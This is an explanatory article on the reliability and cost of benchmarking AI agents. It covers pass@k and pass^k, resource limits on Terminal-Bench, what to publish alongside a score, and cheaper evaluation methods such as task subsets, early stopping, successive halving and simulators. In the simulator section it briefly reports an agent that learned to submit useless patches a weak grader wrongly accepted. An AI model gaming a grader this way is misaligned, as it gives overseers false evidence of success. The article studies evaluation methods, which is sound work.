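If an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts, its average success rate is 60%. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, six contain only failures and 15 contain only successes. Pass@2, the share of pairs with at least one success, is therefore 87%, and pass^2, the share with two successes, is 33%.

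In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks reliably and rarely solves others.

Pass@k is useful when somebody can pick out the correct results, as a programmer with a good test suite can. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that submits expense claims unsupervised. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld in a scaffold called Agent S3. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

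Some of this inconsistency comes from vague instructions, which an agent may interpret differently on each attempt. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the checker required, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Small changes in the environment can also make results less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the desktop had cosmetic changes in two of the three attempts.

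### Anthropic's test of resource limits

Repeating a run doesn't correct a fault that affects every run. If a sandbox has too little memory for a task, ten attempts will give a precise but misleading score.

Anthropic found that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but also treated it as a hard limit, so it shut down any container that exceeded its memory allowance even briefly. The official leaderboard used a more lenient sandbox provider.

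Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | None |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
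| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. For example, if a task allows 2 GB of memory and a correct solution briefly needs 2.3 GB to compile, a strict limit makes it fail, and a little more memory lets it pass. The score rose less than the error rate fell because most of the agents that crashed would not have solved the task anyway.

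Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were also making tasks easier. One task, bn-fit-modify, requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which can use up the memory before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Both approaches can work under a generous memory limit, but a tight limit favors the second because it uses less memory.

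The two limits test different things, and neither is the correct one. Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit for each task, close enough together that scores at either end differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that criterion. A small real effect could still have gone undetected, since a 2-point difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

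The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points, with ten attempts at each of 227 tasks. Anthropic saw the same pattern with several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, though it did not measure this. The cause was probably that its model servers were busier at some hours. Running a benchmark on several days would average out some of that variation.

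Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the agents ran under the same documented conditions. This rule is sensible for large benchmarks, but on a benchmark with 66 or 108 tasks, chance and the choice of tasks can easily produce larger gaps.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers had already found that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently, according to the version 2.1 notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

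Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, reports that agents similarly failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the budget was too small. For version 4.0, Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran calibration experiments that led to the eight-hour time limit and to higher limits on memory and processor capacity. These limits were all chosen so that they would not affect the scores. The maintainers also pinned each task's container image to an exact version.

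Timeouts and other errors became less common. According to Terminal-Bench, most remaining errors are model refusals or replies that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit that limit, and a setting that allows longer replies might have helped.

Not every score was higher on the new version. Sonnet 5 scored 2.2 points lower than on version 3.0, which could be due to chance or to the changed set of tasks.

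Time limits work only if every submission follows them. In 2025 OpenBlock Labs submitted what appeared to be the top score on an earlier version of the benchmark, but it had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the maintainers withdrew the score and asked for a new run. The agent took first place again with the correct limits.

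### What to publish with a score

A published result should include:

- **Resources:** the processors and memory guaranteed to each sandbox, the hard limits, and the type of machine.
- **Limits:** the maximum time, steps, tokens and spending per rollout, and whether the agent knew about them.
- **Agent:** the exact model, reasoning setting, and scaffold with its version. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model label on only 61 of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions.
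- **Attempts:** the number per task, whether the score is an average or a best result, and what the margin of error covers.
- **Errors:** the number of crashes, timeouts, refusals and missing results, and how each one affected the score.

How evaluators count missing results can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI, because of infrastructure problems, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. An agent that solves 70% of 477 tasks would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

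*OSWorld 2.0* discloses its test setup well. It lists the step limit, the pause after each action, the output token limit, the default type of cloud machine, the network connection and the exact benchmark release. But some tasks ran on larger machines "when needed", so another team would also need to know which tasks.

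## Ways to evaluate for less, and what they lose

A team can test an agent more cheaply by running fewer tasks, stopping rollouts before they finish, dropping weak candidates early, reusing old results, or replacing the real environment with a simulated one. Each method introduces its own errors, and several work only on a benchmark that other agents have already completed.

### Running fewer tasks

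A task that every agent solves, or that none does, adds nothing to a ranking. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. The idea comes from item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, one attempt reveals an amount of information about its ability proportional to:

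information = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 for a task with even odds, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.05 at 5%.

A benchmark's maintainers calculate each task's pass rate from the results of at least five to ten agents. They keep the tasks with pass rates of 30–70%, or widen that range if it covers less than a tenth of the benchmark. New agents attempt only those tasks. An occasional full run shows whether the subset still ranks agents correctly, and Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks if the correlation between the subset and full rankings falls below 0.75.

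Ndzomga tested the rule on stored results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds. In each test, Ndzomga chose the tasks without using results from the agents to be ranked. The table shows the rank correlation between scores on the chosen tasks and scores on the full benchmark for five of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | New agent | New scaffold | Later agents | Median saving per agent |
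|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.975 | not available |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 21 of 50 | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.968 | $95 |
| GAIA, general assistance | 82 of 165 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.974 | $70 |
| CORE-Bench, reproducing research | 15 of 45 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.903 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web, live websites | 95 of 300 | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.930 | $189 |

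The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. It failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only 4 of the 65 tasks fell in the band. Random subsets of the same size ranked agents just as well on Terminal-Bench, but on Online Mind2Web their correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on which tasks were drawn.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because the same rollouts count toward both the subset score and the full score, so a lucky success on a chosen task raises both. A fresh run on the subset would probably match the full ranking less closely. A high correlation across agents of very different ability is also weak evidence that the subset can rank two similar agents correctly.

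### The right ranking with the wrong scores

Predicting an agent's full score from a subset of tasks is harder than predicting its rank. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of score predictions with R², which is 1 when they are perfect. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 for new agents but 0.65 for agents with new scaffolds. It was negative for new scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, so guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

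A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows how the two can diverge. Earlier agents found 40 tasks easy, 30 medium and 30 hard, and the subset contains only the medium ones.

| Agent | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Full score | Subset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 12 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| B | 40 | 21 | 2 | 63% | 70% |
| C | 40 | 28 | 7 | 75% | 93% |
| D | 40 | 27 | 18 | 85% | 90% |

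The subset ranks A, B and C correctly, but it scores A too low and C far too high, and it widens the gap between A and B from 13 points to 30. It then ranks C above D, although D is clearly better, because it leaves out the hard tasks where D has its advantage. This can also happen on a real benchmark when a new model is much stronger than the ones used to choose the tasks. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any such jump in ability.

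ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* of WebArena Verified keeps 258 of the 812 tasks, favoring difficult ones. ServiceNow estimated difficulty from eight agents' trajectories, then took up to three tasks from each category on each site, or two if the category was easy. It kept all 48 tasks that involve several sites and left out the other map tasks because of contamination. Nearly half of the chosen tasks have a predicted success rate of 20% or less, so agents will usually score much lower on the subset than on all 812 tasks.

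Choosing only the hardest tasks was the worst strategy in Ndzomga's tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.638, because most agents failed nearly all of those tasks. ServiceNow's limits per category should reduce this problem, and hard tasks become more informative as agents improve, but its documentation gives no rank correlation with the full benchmark. An earlier hard subset, described in *WebArena Verified*, had 137 tasks and was supposed to cut costs by 83%. That figure equals the share of tasks removed, and the real saving was probably smaller because hard tasks tend to take longer.

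### Stopping a rollout early

Evaluating an agent on a subset of tasks still requires running every step of those tasks. EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, ends a rollout once its result looks nearly certain. In one coding rollout of 45 steps, the agent made its only change to the source code, a correct one-line fix, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. Stopping after the fix would have recorded the same success in about half the steps.

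To build the system, Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 finished rollouts on three benchmarks. They cut each rollout off after every step and described the partial run with several hundred numbers. Some are counts of edits, errors and repeated actions, and others summarize the text. For SWE-bench Verified, the numbers also measure how much the agent's work overlaps with the gold patch. They then trained two sets of decision trees on these numbers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure.

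When a new agent runs, both predictors estimate their probabilities after each step. If either estimate reaches a threshold such as 95%, the harness stops the rollout and records the predicted result. Each prediction takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

Shi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one agent at a time, training the predictors on the others and applying them to the missing agent. For Terminal-Bench, they also removed every agent that shared the missing agent's model or, in a separate test, its scaffold. The last column gives the average absolute change in an agent's score.

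| Test | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26.0% | 32.7% | 28.7% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 90% | 25.4% | 42.7% | 27.9% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 85% | 17.7% | 29.2% | 17.4% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon, tool use | 90% | 23.0% | 44.1% | 29.4% | 0.9 points |

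The rankings stayed close to the originals, with correlations of 0.959 to 0.994. A lower threshold saves more steps but leads to more mistakes. At a threshold of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the system saved 63.4% of the steps, and the average error rose to 4.1 points.

The test was easier than some real uses would be. The predictors had learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so they could not work on a new benchmark. All the SWE-bench agents used the same scaffold. Shi and colleagues also picked each threshold using errors from this same test, which makes the trade-off look a little better than it would for a new agent.

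Predictions of success were much less reliable outside SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, only 69% of the rollouts that the system stopped as successes would have succeeded, while 92% of those it stopped as failures would have failed. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure predictor for the Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon rankings.

### Agents that recover late

A failure predictor used alone can only lower an agent's score. If an agent would have found a good approach after 40 steps on a bad one, the harness may stop it at step 35 and record a failure. Such recoveries happen. GTA1, the desktop agent that got stuck trying to change a search engine, escaped from more than half of its loops.

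The score changes fit this concern. On Terminal-Bench with new models, early stopping lowered the 37 agents' scores by an average of 2.0 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.6 points in the OpenHands scaffold and 3.6 in Terminus-2. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points, but the top three agents' scores fell. Strong agents also have more successes to lose, so these figures don't prove that late recovery was the cause.

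The bias matters most when a team is trying to make its agent better at recovering. The predictors were trained on agents that usually failed after getting stuck, so they could stop the improved agent just before it recovers. A team could check for this by letting a random tenth of the rollouts that would have been stopped run to the end, and counting how many succeed.

### Choosing an agent on a budget

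A company that wants to buy one agent needs to find a good one, not rank them all. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, asked how cheaply it could do that. They extracted 58,197 records, each covering one agent's run on one task, from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Seven benchmarks had complete enough data for the main analysis.

Successive halving was the best method overall. Suppose a company has eight agents to compare and $240 to spend. It spends $10 on each and drops the four with the lowest success rates. It then spends $20 on each of the remaining four, drops two, and spends $40 on each of the last two. Most of the money goes to the agents still in contention. But $10 may cover only one or two tasks for an expensive agent, which could then be dropped because of bad luck.

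Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the stored results. Running all 34 SWE-bench agents on all 48 tasks would have cost about $5,400. Successive halving reached the target for $354, or 6.55% of that, compared with $756 for testing every agent on random tasks and $655 for a version of the mid-difficulty rule.

In at least 80% of cases, the method had to pick an agent within the company's price limit whose accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best affordable one. This target was lenient because, with only 48 tasks, many differences fail to reach significance. One agent that cost $34 counted as tied with the $171 leader, although it scored 14.6 points lower. On SciCode, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable choice counted as correct.

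On SWE-bench, with a quarter of the full evaluation budget, successive halving picked the highest-scoring agent 60.5% of the time, and its choices averaged 1.4 points below the best. That is a good result for a company that needs a capable agent but not necessarily the best one.

The simulation also assumed that the company knew the cost of each rollout in advance. With that information, successive halving was the cheapest method on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh. Without it, successive halving was the cheapest on four and went over budget, though only by about $3 on average in the SWE-bench test with a 10% budget.

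### Published costs that disagree

To compare prices fairly, Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of 333 runs from their token logs, using one price list. The median published cost matched the new figure, but for one run in twenty the published cost was at least five times higher. The worst case was a SWE-bench run listed at $489 and recalculated at $42. The leaderboard had apparently counted cached tokens twice.

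Old prices caused other differences. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 were priced at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Those costs may have been correct at the time, but they are five times what the same runs would cost today. If a leaderboard publishes token counts, with cached tokens listed separately, readers can apply current prices themselves.

Task subsets also distort cost estimates. On SWE-bench, tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for mid-difficulty tasks. Estimating the full benchmark's cost from the mid-difficulty tasks gave a figure 20.4% too low. Because hard tasks cost more, dropping them cuts the total cost by more than their share of the tasks. Ndzomga's estimated savings are based on every task costing the same, so they may be too low for SWE-bench.

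Srinivasan and Menzies got a nearly exact estimate for SWE-bench by measuring costs on a separate random sample of tasks. Their data also show how much a subset depends on the runs used to select it. The 30–70% rule selected 27 of their 48 tasks but 21 of Ndzomga's 50, although both studies used results from the same leaderboard.

### Rescoring stored runs

When maintainers repair a checker, they can often apply it to old rollouts without running the agents again. Rescoring a WebArena Verified run requires only the agent's structured answer and the network trace. ServiceNow includes the checker's version and checksums of its code and the task data in each result, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

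Repository benchmarks can do something similar by saving patches and running new tests on them. This needs sandboxes but no model calls, which are normally the larger expense. The three studies on subsets, early stopping and successive halving were affordable because they likewise reused existing results, which others had already paid for.

A stored rollout can't show what a different agent would have done. If the old agent clicked "Orders" at step 5 and the new one clicks "Customers", the recording doesn't include the page that would load next. Rescoring also can't correct for a misleading instruction, because the agent might have acted differently if the instruction had been clear. Rescoring depends on complete records too, and Srinivasan and Menzies could not recover token counts for 42 of the runs they extracted.

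### Replacing the environment with a model

A simulator could predict the missing page. For coding tasks, *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of the environment with language models. The agent still reads and edits real files, but when the agent runs a program, one model predicts the output, and when the agent submits a patch, another predicts the test results. Both models learned from records of real containers.

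Sun and colleagues ran the same agent on SWE-bench Verified with either real or simulated program output, and graded all the final patches with real tests. The agent solved 68.4% of the tasks with real output and 60.2% with their best simulator. This 8.2-point gap is larger than the difference between many neighboring agents on a leaderboard.

Simulated grading was even less accurate. The best model agreed with the real tests on 77% of patches. Its published error rates imply that it passed about 81% of the correct patches and 27% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for two agents with true scores of 60% and 70%, their simulated scores would be about 59% and 65%, shrinking the gap between them by about half.

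The simulator also receives the gold patch, which limits it to tasks with a known solution. It might not save money either. It removes the work of building and storing containers, but it needs its own GPUs, which usually cost far more than containers.

Simulation looks more useful for training. An agent trained on 5,700 simulated rollouts scored 52.2%, while one trained on as many real rollouts scored 51.4%. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) reports that training only on simulated interfaces raised a model's score on a phone benchmark from 0% to 9%. Training can tolerate some wrong feedback as long as the agent improves overall, but there is a limit. With a weaker grading model, Sun and colleagues' agent learned to submit short, useless patches that the grader wrongly accepted.

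Keeping track of changes is especially hard for a simulator. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the current state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them for the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right at least 97.5% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. The test was partly unfair to the models, because an exact match sometimes required a clock time they could not have known, and they ran without extended reasoning.

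More worryingly, a simulator can give a correct reply and still get the state wrong. Such cases made up 50% to 64% of four models' state errors on the harder tests, which involved at least three changes. For example, an agent could read "order canceled" while the simulated database still held the order, and a checker that inspects the final state would then fail the agent even though it had done everything right.

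Some benchmarks simulate the user instead of the computer, as *OSWorld 2.0* does in six tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), changing the simulated user can move an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated users made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. These errors can cancel out in an overall average, so *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and human results separately at six levels of difficulty.

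Robotics researchers have had better results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a learned simulator whose scores for eight robot-control programs correlated at 0.989 with real-world results. It also describes a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. When the two kinds of trial agreed poorly, the simulated ones added no precision. A benchmark designer would therefore need some real trials to learn whether the simulated ones help.

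### Making the agent itself cheaper

Prompt caching and smaller images lower the bill without changing what the agent does, whereas using a cheaper model for some steps changes its behavior. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a small model by default. One monitor checks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated actions, and switches to a large model. Another checks for completed stages of the task, after which a stronger model reviews the work and takes over if something is wrong.

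| Agent on OSWorld | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 |

The combination cost 61% less than Kimi K2.5 alone and completed about seven fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. On WebArena Verified, adding a small model to GPT-5.2 cut the cost per task from $0.335 to $0.208, and the score fell from 60.1% to 58.8%.

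This is a good way to build an affordable agent, but the small model took about 60% of the steps, so the 58.2% score measures the combination and can't stand in for a test of Kimi K2.5. Testing the combination makes sense for a team that plans to use it, but finding out what Kimi K2.5 can do requires paying to run it at every step.

### Matching the method to the purpose

| Method | Routine development | Public ranking | Absolute level of ability |
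|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-difficulty subset | Suitable | Suitable for clear differences | Unsuitable |
| Early stopping | Suitable, unless the change affects recovery | Suitable for a first screening | Unsuitable |
| Successive halving | Suitable for choosing among many versions | Unsuitable, since it drops agents early | Unsuitable |
| Rescoring stored runs | Suitable for testing a new checker | Suitable if every agent has complete records | Suitable for agents already tested |
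| Simulated environment | Suitable with real spot checks | Unsuitable so far | Unsuitable so far |
| Switching between models | Suitable if users will get the combination | Suitable as a separate entry | Describes only the combination |

During development, a team mostly wants to know whether today's version is better than yesterday's, so it can accept a score that is two points off if the error is similar for both versions. Combining a subset with early stopping would save more than either alone, but probably less than their separate savings suggest, because the subset favors tasks with even odds of success, and the results of those tasks are hardest to predict.

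Advice on public rankings conflicts. Ndzomga would use subsets for routine leaderboard updates and do full runs only at the start, for occasional checks and after big jumps in ability. Shi and colleagues say that official scores should come from complete rollouts. Their advice is safer near the top of a leaderboard, where agents are often only a point or two apart, but a subset is enough to show that a new entry belongs in the bottom half.

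Some decisions depend on the score itself, such as whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised or capable enough to need stricter security. Early stopping is especially risky for the security decision because it can make a capable agent look weaker than it is. If a full run costs too much, a random sample of tasks is better than one chosen by difficulty because it doesn't bias the score, though it is less dependable for ranking agents. At a score of 50%, a random sample of 100 tasks would give a margin of error of about 10 points, provided that every rollout runs to the end in the real environment.
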